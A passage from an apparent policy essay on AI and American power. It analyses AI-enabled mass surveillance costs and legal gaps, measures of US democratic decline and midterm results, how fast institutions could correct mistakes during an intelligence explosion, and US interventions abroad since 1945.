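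Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Congress had briefly extended it twice without settling whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for an American's communications. Collection continues because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved another year of it in March. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported in November that this approval runs out on 17 March 2027. After that, agencies would generally need a court order for each target. By 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to restore Section 702 through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Two Senate committee chairmen have suggested continuing the programme by executive order "if necessary". That would resemble the situation in 2001, when a president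 authorised surveillance without a statute.

### Buying data and joining databases

An agency can learn where an American has been without using Section 702, by buying the data. Many phone apps sell their users' locations to data brokers, who resell them. In 2018, in *Carpenter v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a phone's location history from a phone company. Government lawyers have argued that this applies when the state compels a company to hand over data, not when it buys the data like any other customer. According to a senator's speech in the Congressional Record (2026), the FBI's director confirmed in the spring that the bureau buys Americans' location data, and the Pentagon and the immigration and border agencies can buy it too. In April 2024, the House passed a bill to end such purchases, but the Senate never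 voted on it.

The government also holds a great deal of data that citizens had to give it, such as tax returns, benefit claims and medical bills. Agencies have traditionally kept these records separate. The Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed after Watergate, restricts sharing between agencies but lets an agency share its records for "routine uses", which it defines by publishing a notice.

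In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records, saying that separate databases hid waste and fraud. The following month the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to give immigration officers taxpayers' addresses to help them find people, and its acting head resigned. The IRS handed over about 47,000 addresses before a federal judge stopped further transfers in November. In a separate case, the Supreme Court let DOGE's staff see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued.

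Matching records catches fraud, and many democracies link their databases. The risk comes from using records for purposes people did not expect when they supplied them. A tax return shows where someone works, and purchased location data shows whether they attended a protest.

### The cost of reading everything

Data was already cheap to collect, and surveillance was limited mainly by a shortage of people to read it. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) notes that East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for 16 million people. At the same ratio, the United States would need about 6 million employees and informants.

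AI removes most of that labour. Suppose that each of 340 million Americans produces 20,000 tokens a day. (A token is a word or part of one, so this is about 15,000 words, roughly what a person says aloud in a day.) At $0.10 per million tokens, the cost of having a model read it all is:

340,000,000 × 20,000 = 6.8 trillion tokens a day

6,800,000 × $0.10 = $680,000 a day, or about $250 million a year

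A person reading 250 words a minute would need an hour to read the words one citizen produces in a day. Reading every citizen's words would therefore take 42.5 million people working eight hours a day, every day of the year.

The price depends on how capable the model has to be. The list prices below are from 2025, and the comparison is with the $106.3 billion Congress gave the intelligence agencies for 2024.

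| Model | Price per million tokens read | Cost per year | Share of intelligence budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | $0.05 | $124 million | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.10 | $248 million | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | $1.25 | $3.1 billion | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5.00 | $12.4 billion | 11.7% |

An agency could combine two rows of the table by having a cheap model read everything and pass the most interesting 1% to the most expensive model. The second step would add only $124 million a year. Writing summaries costs more per token than reading, but a 200-token note on every citizen every day would cost about $10 million a year at $0.40 per million tokens. Storage, transcription and investigators would cost extra.

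Errors are a bigger problem than money if the aim is to catch terrorists. Suppose one American in 100,000 is planning an attack, and a model flags 99% of the plotters and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 3,400 plotters and 340,000 innocent people. A government that wanted to intimidate its critics would worry much less about mistakes. Critics also outnumber terrorists, and many state their views openly.

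The calculation assumes that the agency already has the text, but it mostly doesn't. When a grand jury ordered the messaging service Signal to hand over data in October 2026, the company could give only the account's creation date and last connection date. Signal's encryption keeps the company from reading messages. Ordinary email and many cloud backups are much easier to obtain. The rules on access matter more when reading is cheap, because they are now nearly the only limit on surveillance.

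### Legal limits that assume human labour

Several of those rules were adequate partly because watching people was hard work. In 1983 the Supreme Court allowed police to follow a car with a radio beeper, reasoning that anyone could have seen the car on the road. In a 2012 case before the Court, police had tracked a car by GPS for four weeks. Justice Samuel Alito observed that practical limits had once been the best protection of privacy, since few investigations could justify the expense of watching someone for so long.

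Definitions can also depend on human attention. Until 2016, Pentagon rules treated information as "collected" only once an employee had received it for use. Under those rules, a machine could have stored millions of messages that did not count as collected.

The rules for Section 702 have a similar weakness. The FBI's extra safeguards apply when someone uses a search term likely to identify a particular American. An analyst could instead ask an AI system which people in a set of messages are organising opposition to a policy, without naming anyone. The question would still be illegal if it was not designed to find foreign intelligence, but the lawyers and auditors who check searches for Americans might never see it. The dispute over filtering tools is an early example. Three people now review each of the FBI's searches for Americans, which is manageable for 7,413 searches a year. Reviewing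 every search this way would be impossible if software in effect searched for everyone every day, unless AI did the reviewing as well.

Bought data raises a different problem, because courts have usually asked whether the government obtained information lawfully and paid less attention to what it did afterwards. If an agency bought a year of location records without names, AI could identify each phone's owner from where the phone is at night, then list the owner's church, doctor, friends and political meetings. On the government's view of purchases, none of these steps needs a warrant, though together they reveal far more than a police officer could learn by following the owner for a day.

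Courts might not accept that view. The *Carpenter* ruling rested partly on how much a long record of someone's movements reveals. In a terrorism case, a federal judge in New York ruled in December 2024 that the FBI had needed a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about an American resident, even though it had collected the data lawfully. She still let prosecutors use the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith. The Decoder reported that Amodei, whose company refused to support domestic mass surveillance, wants new statutes or even a constitutional amendment to fill the gap.

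### Two readings of the record

| Programme | Time before the public learned of it | How it came out | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO | 15 years | A burglary | FBI domestic intelligence, under new guidelines |
| Copying of telegrams | 30 years | Investigations by Congress and the press | NSA interception, with court orders for targets in the United States |
| Warrantless wiretapping | 4 years | Leaks to a newspaper | Much of it, with yearly court approval |
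| Bulk phone records | About 12 years, though a newspaper reported part of it in 2006 | Snowden's leak | Phone companies kept the records, and agencies could request some of them |
| Improper Section 702 searches | About 3 years | Government auditors and the FISA court | The database, and searches without a warrant |

Optimists can fairly say that American institutions corrected these programmes. The abuses also became less severe. In the 1960s, the FBI set out to ruin people, whereas most of its recent violations were searches that staff should not have run. The government exposed these improper searches itself, without a burglary or a leak, and the inspector general credits oversight with both the exposure and the reforms.

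Pessimists point out how long correction took. They also note that after 2005 Congress legalised much of what it had discovered, and that the 2024 law tightening FBI searches also widened the range of companies that must help with collection. The Justice Department promised to use the wider definition narrowly, and the oversight board's staff report that the department says it is doing so, but a later administration could drop the promise. The table leaves out any programme that nobody has exposed, so it probably makes correction look more reliable than it is.

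AI strengthens the pessimists' case. COINTELPRO and Bush's wiretapping needed many agents and analysts, any of whom could have leaked. A programme run mostly by software would need fewer people, and AI would also make leakers easier to find. In early 2013 the Justice Department secretly obtained two months of Associated Press journalists' phone records to identify a source. An agency that could read everyone's records could search for a source without first guessing which journalists to investigate.

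Still, the fall in the FBI's searches is hard to dismiss, even if the count is incomplete. Strict rules, backed by audits, changed what thousands of employees did within a few years. The same approach could work for AI if the law required a permanent log of everything an AI system read or inferred about Americans, and if the auditors were independent of the people they audited, though auditors have been losing that independence.

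### How China's system differs

The number of cameras is a poor measure of the difference between Chinese and American surveillance. An industry estimate for 2018 put China at one camera for every 4.1 people and the United States at one for every 4.6, but most American cameras belong to shops, offices and households. Chinese police can connect public cameras to identity records and to accounts that people must register under their real names.

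In Xinjiang, the police combined such sources in a system that flagged people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered its phone app in 2019 and found that it treated people as suspicious for using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours. Leaked documents show that in one week of June 2017 the system flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region, and officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps. No American programme since COINTELPRO has come close to that in purpose or effect. Page cites a study which found that unrest elsewhere in China led local governments to buy more facial recognition.

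Remedies differ just as much. Chinese police can approve their own wiretaps in criminal cases. Chinese citizens can sue companies for misusing personal data, and a law lecturer won such a case after a wildlife park in Hangzhou demanded a scan of his face, but they have no realistic way to stop surveillance by the Party. Americans who sue their government over surveillance often lose because they cannot prove that a secret programme affected them. They can still win some cases, and they can elect legislators who want to change the law.

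American law protects foreigners much less than it protects Americans. Section 702 exists to collect foreigners' messages, and a warrant requirement for searches would protect only Americans. A 2022 executive order lets people in some allied countries complain to a special American review body, which is more than China offers. But many people outside both countries keep their email and files with American companies, so American agencies may be better placed than Chinese agencies to read them.

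An American lead in AI would do little to prevent this kind of surveillance in China. Reading 20,000 tokens a day from each of 1.4 billion people would cost about $1 billion a year at the same price of $0.10 per million tokens, and models somewhat behind the best are good enough to do it. The Chinese state already has most of the data and faces few legal obstacles. The lead could affect whether China can impose its system on other countries, and how much surveillance the American government permits itself in the name of staying ahead.

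## Whether American institutions would correct mistakes in time

COINTELPRO ran for 15 years before the public learned of it, but Congress then reined in the agencies responsible. Many people who prefer an American lead in AI base a self-correction argument on this pattern. They expect America to make serious mistakes with AI and then find and reverse them, whereas they expect a one-party state to hide its mistakes.

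Besides voters, courts and the press, America has opposition politicians and rival AI companies that gain from exposing failures, and states that can pass laws when Congress doesn't. In China, the Communist Party has to find and reverse its own mistakes, and the officials who would have to report them are often the ones who made them.

The best-known evidence comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that no functioning democracy with a free press had ever suffered a major famine. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported inflated harvest figures, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. India was also poor but had no comparable famine after independence. Sen added that India tolerated everyday malnutrition, which killed enormous numbers of people over the decades. Newspapers and voters react more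 strongly to sudden disasters than to slow ones, so the argument applies better to an AI system that shuts down a power grid than to people gradually losing influence to machines.

### How far American checks weakened in 2025

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, tries to measure whether such institutions still work. Its annual report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), found that American democracy fell further in 2025 than in any other year since V-Dem's data begin in 1789. The United States dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries, and its level of democracy returned to that of 1965. For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem no longer classifies it as a liberal democracy. The main problem now is that other institutions do little to restrain the president, whereas in the 1960s many states kept black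 citizens from voting.

V-Dem relies on the judgment of people who study a country to measure how well its legislature restrains the president, because nobody can observe this directly. More than 4,200 experts worldwide answer questions such as how likely the legislature is to investigate illegal conduct by the executive, mostly on scales from 0 to 4. The American score on that question fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025. Several experts answer each question, and a statistical model adjusts for differences in how strict and reliable they are. V-Dem then combines the results into indices between 0 and 1.

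| V-Dem index for the United States | 2023 or 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Electoral democracy | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Civil liberties and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The last three rows make up the liberal part of the index. Let L be their average, and let E be the electoral democracy index raised to the power 1.585. The liberal democracy index is then:

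0.25E + 0.25L + 0.5EL

Because of the final term, good elections and strong checks each count for less in a country that lacks the other.

Legislative constraints fell by 29% to their lowest level in over a century. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress in 2025 and seldom challenged the president. Congress passed 49 laws that year, almost all on minor matters, while Trump signed 225 executive orders and repeatedly cancelled or redirected spending that Congress had approved. He also dismissed the inspectors general of at least 17 agencies, which is a bad sign for Rozenshtein's proposal to create an inspector general for AI.

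### Whether the experts exaggerate

Alarming news may affect the scores that experts give democracies. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared expert ratings with countable facts, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits. The counts showed little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade, but the expert ratings showed a decline. Little and Meng suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem researchers replied that leaders can weaken a democracy in ways that such counts miss, and that they found little evidence of growing pessimism in their data.

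Little and Meng studied the world average before Trump's second term, so they didn't show that V-Dem is wrong about the United States. But experts do seem somewhat too pessimistic. Bright Line Watch, which regularly surveys American political scientists, found that its respondents had predicted bad events too often, and it now adjusts their forecasts to allow for this.

Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators also criticized the annual report, writing in a commentary that it overstates the global decline and uses inflated language. They pointed out that the boundaries between V-Dem's categories are arbitrary, which makes the United States' loss of "liberal democracy" status less important than the fall in its score. They accepted that the United States had declined and called this the year's "big story".

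Other ratings fell too. Freedom House, a Washington organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave the United States 81 points out of 100 for 2025, down from more than 90 a decade earlier, according to *U.S. democracy ratings hit new lows as public dissatisfaction grows, report finds* (2026). In Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), political scientists' rating of American democracy fell from 67 out of 100 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, then rose to 60 in July 2026, recovering half of the loss before the midterm elections. As late as May, federal judges, lawyers and law professors put the rule of law at its lowest level in at least a decade, according to a survey described in UCLA School of Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026).

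The political scientists disagreed about how serious the damage was. In July, 55% thought the country had free and fair elections with moderate checks on those in power, while 41% thought it had tilted elections and weak checks. V-Dem's 2025 data could not resolve this disagreement, because V-Dem reassesses election quality only in years when a country holds elections.

### The midterm elections of November 2026

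The administration had pressured the election system beforehand. It demanded voter registration lists from nearly every state and sued the 24 that refused. In July 2026 Trump dismissed the three remaining members of the federal commission that certifies voting systems, according to Issue One's *2026 election health check* (2026). The agency that protects election computers from hackers had also lost many of its staff. But the Constitution largely leaves elections to the states. When Trump tried in 2025 to require proof of citizenship for voter registration, courts blocked much of his order.

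The president's party then lost badly. Democrats took nine Republican seats in the Senate, their biggest midterm gain since 1958, and will have a 56–44 majority (Associated Press, 2026, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*). By 4 December they had won 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173 (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The last two House seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoff elections on 12 December. *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026) lists the candidates.

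Several close races gave losing candidates a chance to reject the result. In southern Minnesota, officials recounted over 325,000 ballots by hand and found that the Republican incumbent had lost by 317 votes. Virginia Foxx, a Republican who had represented part of North Carolina for more than 20 years, conceded after a recount and said she was proud of her country's "fair and free elections" (Curran, *Democrats Secure Largest House Majority of 21st Century*, 2026). Trump treated the defeat as real when he complained that the country had taken a "giant step back in history" (CBS News, *2026 midterm election live updates*, 2026) and claimed that his party would have won in a landslide with him on the ballot.

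This is strong evidence that American voters can still remove a governing party from power in Congress, but weaker evidence about a closer contest. Overturning a majority this large would have meant changing the results in dozens of districts, and Trump's own office was not at stake, unlike in 2020, when he tried to overturn the election. The 2028 presidential election will be a harder test. Political scientists in the July survey expected American democracy to score 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins that election, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and 49 if a Republican with his endorsement wins.

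The new Congress can investigate the administration, deny it funding and block its nominees for courts and agencies. But Democrats are well short of the 290 representatives and 67 senators needed to override a veto, so a binding federal AI law would still need Trump's signature or many Republican votes. V-Dem's formula gives a rough idea of how much of the 2025 decline in its liberal democracy index this Congress could reverse. If legislative constraints returned to 0.86 and nothing else changed, the index would rise by about 0.05, roughly a quarter of that decline.

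### What courts and states corrected

In 2025 Trump used a 1977 emergency-powers law to put tariffs on imports from most of the world. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law gave him no such power. He called the ruling "terrible" and the justices "fools", then imposed a new global tariff of 10% under another law. Nord and colleagues describe this as getting around the court. But the second law allows such tariffs for only 150 days unless Congress extends them, so the ruling left him with less power than he had claimed.

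Courts also restrained Trump's deployments of troops in American cities. But the Supreme Court has given presidents more power in other areas. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it struck down legal protections against dismissal for the heads of independent agencies. If Congress created an independent agency to supervise AI, a president might be able to dismiss its leaders as easily as other appointees.

States have done more than Congress to regulate AI. California and New York passed transparency laws for frontier developers while federal bills stalled. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, which suggests that states have defenders in both parties. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Even if the laws survive, states can make companies report accidents but have little say over how the military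 and intelligence agencies use AI.

The press has exposed mistakes at AI companies, but sometimes too late to prevent harm, as with the internal warnings at OpenAI.

### Whether the checks are fast enough

All of these institutions work at human speed. In Davidson's example of an intelligence explosion, AI makes three years of ordinary progress in four months. The table applies that example to some recent American corrections.

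| Correction | Time it took | Ordinary AI progress in that time during the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Lin's suspension of the order against Anthropic | 27 days | 8 months |
| Judge Breyer's ruling on troops in Los Angeles | Almost 3 months | About 2 years |
| The Supreme Court's ruling on tariffs | About a year | All 3 years |
| California's AI transparency law, from the first bill to the law taking effect | 23 months | All 3 years |
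| A congressional election | Up to 2 years, plus 2 months before the winners take office | Probably all 3 years |

Congressional elections happen every two years, so a four-month intelligence explosion starting at a random time would have a one in six chance of including one. Even then, the winners might not take office until the explosion was over. American institutions' ability to correct mistakes is therefore much more useful in a slow transition, when courts could finish even long cases in time.

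Some checks can be quicker. A judge can issue an emergency order within days. California's law requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. But Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has stopped lower courts from issuing nationwide injunctions and has paused many of their orders against Trump's policies. People can still seek broad protection through class actions, but these take more work to set up.

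AI could also help the people who run these checks. A congressional committee might use it to read a million documents in an afternoon, and a court to prepare a case in days. Deliberation is harder to speed up, because both sides need time to answer each other and voters need time to hear about a problem and change their minds. The committee would also be at a disadvantage if the company or agency it was investigating had kept better AI for itself.

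A slow check can still be effective if nobody may act until it is complete. A drug company can't sell a new medicine while regulators are still reviewing it, whereas importers paid Trump's tariffs for months while judges considered whether they were legal. If a government agency needed approval from Congress before using a powerful AI system, as Rozenshtein suggests, a slow review would delay the agency instead of leaving the public exposed. The rule would also delay the use of systems that turned out to be safe, and might reduce the US lead over China. Congress would have to pass it before an intelligence explosion began, since it would be unlikely to do so in four months.

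### How other countries recovered

Nord and colleagues estimate that roughly 70% of the episodes of democratic decline in the current worldwide wave, which began in the 1990s, have reversed. Elections were often the turning point, and most recoveries began around the end of the first electoral cycle. This is encouraging for the United States, which has just held its first national election since the decline of 2025.

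But recovery can be slow and incomplete. Poland's Law and Justice party weakened the courts and the media after 2015. Voters removed it in 2023, but by 2025 Polish democracy had not returned to its 2015 level. Zambians voted out an increasingly authoritarian president in 2021. Four years later, V-Dem classified the country as an autocracy again because the new government had also attacked rights and institutions. The political scientists Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr argue that nearly 90% of apparent recoveries have been short-lived.

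These recoveries also happened while rulers still needed other people. Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, plotted to stay in power after losing the 2022 election, and is now in prison for attempting a coup. The commanders of the army and the air force testified that they had refused to join him. A president with obedient military AI might not have needed them. The 70% figure is thus a reasonable guide to whether America will recover from the decline of 2025, but a poor one to whether it could recover from a leader who already had such AI.

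### How China reversed zero-Covid

China can change course very quickly when its leaders decide to. Under the zero-Covid policy, officials tried to stop every outbreak with mass testing and lockdowns, and in spring 2022 they confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months. On 24 November a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Many Chinese people said lockdown barriers had trapped the victims, which officials denied, and protests spread to several cities. The government abandoned most of the policy on 7 December, 13 days after the fire, which was faster than any correction in the table.

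China probably had other reasons besides the protests to end its zero-Covid policy. The policy was ruining local governments' finances and failing to contain the virus, and Beijing had begun to relax it earlier in November. But the policy had kept deaths very low for two years, while more than a million Americans died of Covid, so open debate had not led to a better outcome in the United States.

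The reversal also shows that China lacks safe ways to challenge its leaders. The leadership had tied the policy to Xi Jinping's personal authority, so experts could not safely campaign against it, and the government did too little to prepare for its end. Many people over 80 had not had a booster when the government lifted restrictions. The authorities reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals over the next five weeks, but one study later estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in two months. No opposition party could press the government about the difference, and police tracked down some of the protesters.

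A Chinese leadership that recognised a dangerous AI project might stop it sooner than America could, but nobody in China could overrule a leader who missed the danger. In a slow transition, the American system's many ways of finding mistakes should matter more than China's ability to decide quickly. In a very fast transition, both countries would depend largely on the judgment of a few people already in charge.

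A fast transition therefore narrows the gap, because it removes an advantage that America has and China mostly lacks. Suppose America's ability to correct its mistakes accounts for half of the 0.5 gap in the earlier invented values. If the transition were too fast for that ability to matter, a US-led outcome would be worth 0.55 instead of 0.8, and the tolerable added risk from racing would fall from 13.3% to 9.5%. Racing would probably also speed up the transition, leaving courts and voters less time to correct mistakes.

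## What American conduct abroad since 1945 suggests

American checks and balances do little to protect people in other countries, and an American lead in AI would weaken their governments relative to Washington. The best evidence about what might follow is how the United States has behaved toward much weaker countries.

### The atomic monopoly

From July 1945 until August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, which makes those years the closest parallel to a decisive lead in a new technology. America dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945, killing more than 100,000 people. It never threatened to attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building a bomb, although some people thought it should. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if America were realistic, it would destroy the atomic facilities of any country that was not a firm ally. The philosopher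 Bertrand Russell suggested threatening war to make Moscow accept international control.

In June 1946, Truman's government proposed international control of atomic energy. Under the Baruch Plan, a new agency would have run all dangerous atomic work worldwide. The United States would have given up its bombs only once inspections were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own bomb project at the start. Moscow wanted America to disarm first, and the talks failed.

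The monopoly was also weaker than it sounds. America had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. It had cut its armed forces from 12 million people to about 1.5 million, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of western Europe in response to an American attack. American intelligence thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953, so few officials in Washington felt that time was running out.

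NSC-68, a secret US strategy paper of April 1950, rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. It argued that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would face only the second, moral objection. American restraint during the nuclear monopoly is therefore only modest evidence that American leaders would hold back if they were sure of winning.

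### Aid and alliances

The United States gave western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan between 1948 and 1952, or about 5% of one year's American GDP. It also offered aid to the Soviet bloc, but Stalin refused and made Poland and Czechoslovakia refuse. The United States also wanted customers for its exports and feared that poor Europeans would turn to communism. Still, a country that produced about half of the world's manufactured goods could have demanded far more in return.

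In 1986 the Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad called American influence in postwar western Europe an "empire by invitation", because governments there asked for American money and troops and were often keener to receive them than Washington was to supply them. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry's 2001 book *After Victory* explained why such an arrangement might suit both sides. A country that has just won a war can't be sure its advantage will last, so it may accept limits on its power in return for lasting cooperation. Weaker countries join because shared institutions make it harder for the leader to dominate or abandon them. Ikenberry thought democracies could make this bargain more credibly, since foreigners can watch their debates and lobby their officials.

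Members could also leave. In 1966 France withdrew from NATO's military command and told American troops to leave the country, which they did. When Hungary tried to leave the Soviet alliance in 1956, Soviet forces overthrew its government and killed about 2,500 people. The contrast is strong evidence that an American-led order can be much better for its members than a dictatorship's. It is a weaker guide to AI, because Ikenberry's bargain depends on a leader who expects to need other countries later, and a country with permanent military superiority might not expect that.

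### Attempts to overthrow governments

Outside western Europe, American conduct was often much harsher. For her book *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke used records from the National Archives and several presidential libraries to compile the first systematic dataset of American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War. She counted 64 covert attempts and six overt ones between 1947 and 1989. The covert methods included assassination, sponsoring coups, arming dissidents and secretly funding political parties.

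*Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of scholarly reviews of the book, reports that only 25 of the 64 covert operations (39%) replaced their targets. Four of the six overt attempts (66%) did so, according to SoBrief's *Covert Regime Change*, an online summary of the book. The covert operations most often succeeded against weak countries that were already democracies and allies, which were hardly the main threats to America.

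O'Rourke argues that American leaders tried to replace foreign governments for security, not to spread democracy. They did so when a government's policies had long clashed with America's and a plausible replacement was available. They usually acted in secret because it cost less, even though open force was more likely to work. Governments that America installed were no less likely than those it had left alone to get into military disputes with it over the next decade, and no more likely to vote with it at the United Nations. Governments that survived an attempt became more hostile.

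Targeted countries were also more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing afterward. Some of them were probably unstable already, so the interventions may not account for the whole difference. But the connection is plain enough in Guatemala, where the CIA helped overthrow an elected president in 1954. A civil war that began six years later killed about 200,000 people.

The high failure rate limited what America could do to other countries, and AI might lower that rate by improving intelligence, planning and deception. If the 64 covert operations had succeeded as often as the overt ones, they would have removed about 43 governments instead of 25. Leaders might also have attempted more operations, because according to O'Rourke they considered the chance of success before acting.

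### Interventions in elections

America also tried to influence foreign governments by intervening in their elections. Levin (2016), in *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers*, counted 81 American interventions and 36 Soviet or Russian ones between 1946 and 2000. Together, the two powers intervened in about one in nine of the period's 937 competitive national elections for the executive.

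Levin counted an act only if a government deliberately tried to help or hurt one side and the act involved significant expense or risk, such as the expense of a campaign or the risk of a public failure. In Thailand in 1969, for example, the United States secretly gave millions of dollars to the party it favoured. Praise alone for a candidate didn't count. Levin used congressional investigations, declassified documents, memoirs and histories for the American cases, and relied mainly on files that the KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin copied over 12 years and smuggled to the West for the Soviet ones.

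Levin's *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* found that the side a foreign power helped gained about 3% of the vote on average. If those votes came from a single opponent, the margin would change by about six points, enough to decide many elections. Open threats and promises worked better than secret help. Before Yugoslavia's election in 2000, America publicly promised to lift sanctions if Slobodan Milošević lost. Levin estimated that without such help the opposition candidate would only have tied with Milošević in the first round, and Milošević could then have stolen the election.

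That intervention helped remove an authoritarian ruler, so not every intervention in the count was an attack on democracy. The difference between 81 and 36 also doesn't show that Moscow was more restrained, because Soviet leaders had abolished competitive elections in eastern Europe and had no need to influence votes there. The American figure excludes coups, as Levin told WLRN (2016).

### The wars after 2001

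After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no country could match American power for almost two decades. The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 because the Taliban had sheltered the people behind the September 11 attacks. It invaded Iraq in 2003, saying that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, which inspectors never found.

*The True Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (2026), from Brown University's Costs of War project, estimates that violence had killed between 905,000 and 940,000 people in the main war zones by 2023, including more than 408,000 civilians. Another 3.6 to 3.8 million are estimated to have died indirectly, for example from hunger and disease after hospitals and water systems failed. By 2021 the American government had spent or committed an estimated $8 trillion.

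The indirect deaths are not a count of bodies. The researchers multiplied the deaths from violence by four, a typical ratio in studies of earlier wars:

4 × 905,000 ≈ 3.6 million, and 4 × 940,000 ≈ 3.8 million

The true ratio may be higher or lower in any one country. *How Death Outlives War*, the project's study of indirect deaths, also does not attribute the deaths to any single party, because many governments and armed groups fought in these wars. In Yemen, for example, Saudi Arabia and the Houthi rebels did most of the fighting. The total therefore greatly overstates how many people American forces killed. Iraq, however, is a clear case of a war that America chose to start when no rival could stop it.

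### Iran, Venezuela and Greenland in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In a letter to Congress two days later, the White House (2026) said that Iran was still seeking nuclear weapons, that its missiles threatened American forces and allies, and that repeated attempts at diplomacy had failed. Trump claimed authority for the strikes as commander in chief and described them as collective self-defence.

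The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to get approval from Congress for hostilities. When the deadline for the Iran war came on 1 May, Trump wrote that the hostilities had "terminated", though he called the threat from Iran significant, according to PBS's *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026). His lawyers relied on a ceasefire that began in April. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) rejects this argument and says that the war also violates the Constitution and the UN Charter. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June that was meant to end the war. In late November they were still exchanging strikes, and the American navy was blockading Iranian ports, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

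The Venezuelan operation was much shorter. In January American forces raided Caracas, killed dozens of people, captured President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York to face drug charges. The administration called this law enforcement. Maduro was a dictator who had almost certainly lost the 2024 election, but Trump said that America would "run" Venezuela for a time and spoke openly about its oil. He initially accepted Maduro's vice-president as acting leader instead of installing the opposition.

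Trump also demanded control of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. He said America needed it to defend the Arctic against Russia and China. In January he threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him. Share prices fell and European governments discussed retaliation. Within days he ruled out force and withdrew the threat. Europe's economy is large enough that retaliation would have hurt America, which gave him a reason to back down. The same threat might have worked against a Europe that depended on American AI for its defence and much of its economy.

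### Tariffs, sanctions and chips

In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly to protect his ally Jair Bolsonaro, whom Brazil was prosecuting for plotting a coup. Trump declared a national emergency to justify the tariff, although America sold more goods to Brazil than it bought from it. Brazilian judges convicted Bolsonaro anyway.

By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned 11 judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court, mainly over the court's investigations of American forces in Afghanistan and its arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The administration justified the sanctions on the grounds that neither America nor Israel had joined the court. The court holds that it may judge crimes committed on its members' territory, whoever commits them. A French judge on the list said that American companies such as Amazon and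 PayPal had closed his accounts, a kind of penalty that AI could automate.

Chips give Washington leverage over whole countries. Its export rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so it can affect sales between two foreign companies. In 2024 the Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment in connection with a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft and access to American technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let 18 allies buy AI chips freely and capped sales to most other countries, to keep the chips from China. The Trump administration cancelled the rule four months later, saying it treated dozens of friendly countries as second-class. Washington has continued to negotiate access with individual governments, which may leave a small country with less room to bargain than a published rule would.

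None of this is violent, and keeping advanced chips from the Chinese military is a legitimate aim. But a country that needs permission to buy the computers that run its hospitals or army has good reason to avoid offending whoever grants it. That leverage would grow as AI became more important.

### What people in other countries think

Foreign opinion of the United States has fallen sharply. Gallup asks people in more than 130 countries whether they approve of the leadership of several great powers. *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings* (Ray, Vigers and Ritter, 2026) reports that China was ahead of the United States by its widest margin in nearly 20 years. In Germany, approval of American leadership fell by 39 points in a year. Gallup conducted these interviews in 2025, before the Iran war. Pew interviewed 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026 and found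 a similar pattern.

| Median result across countries | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of its leadership (Gallup, 2025) | 31% | 36% |
| Disapprove of its leadership (Gallup, 2025) | 48% | 37% |
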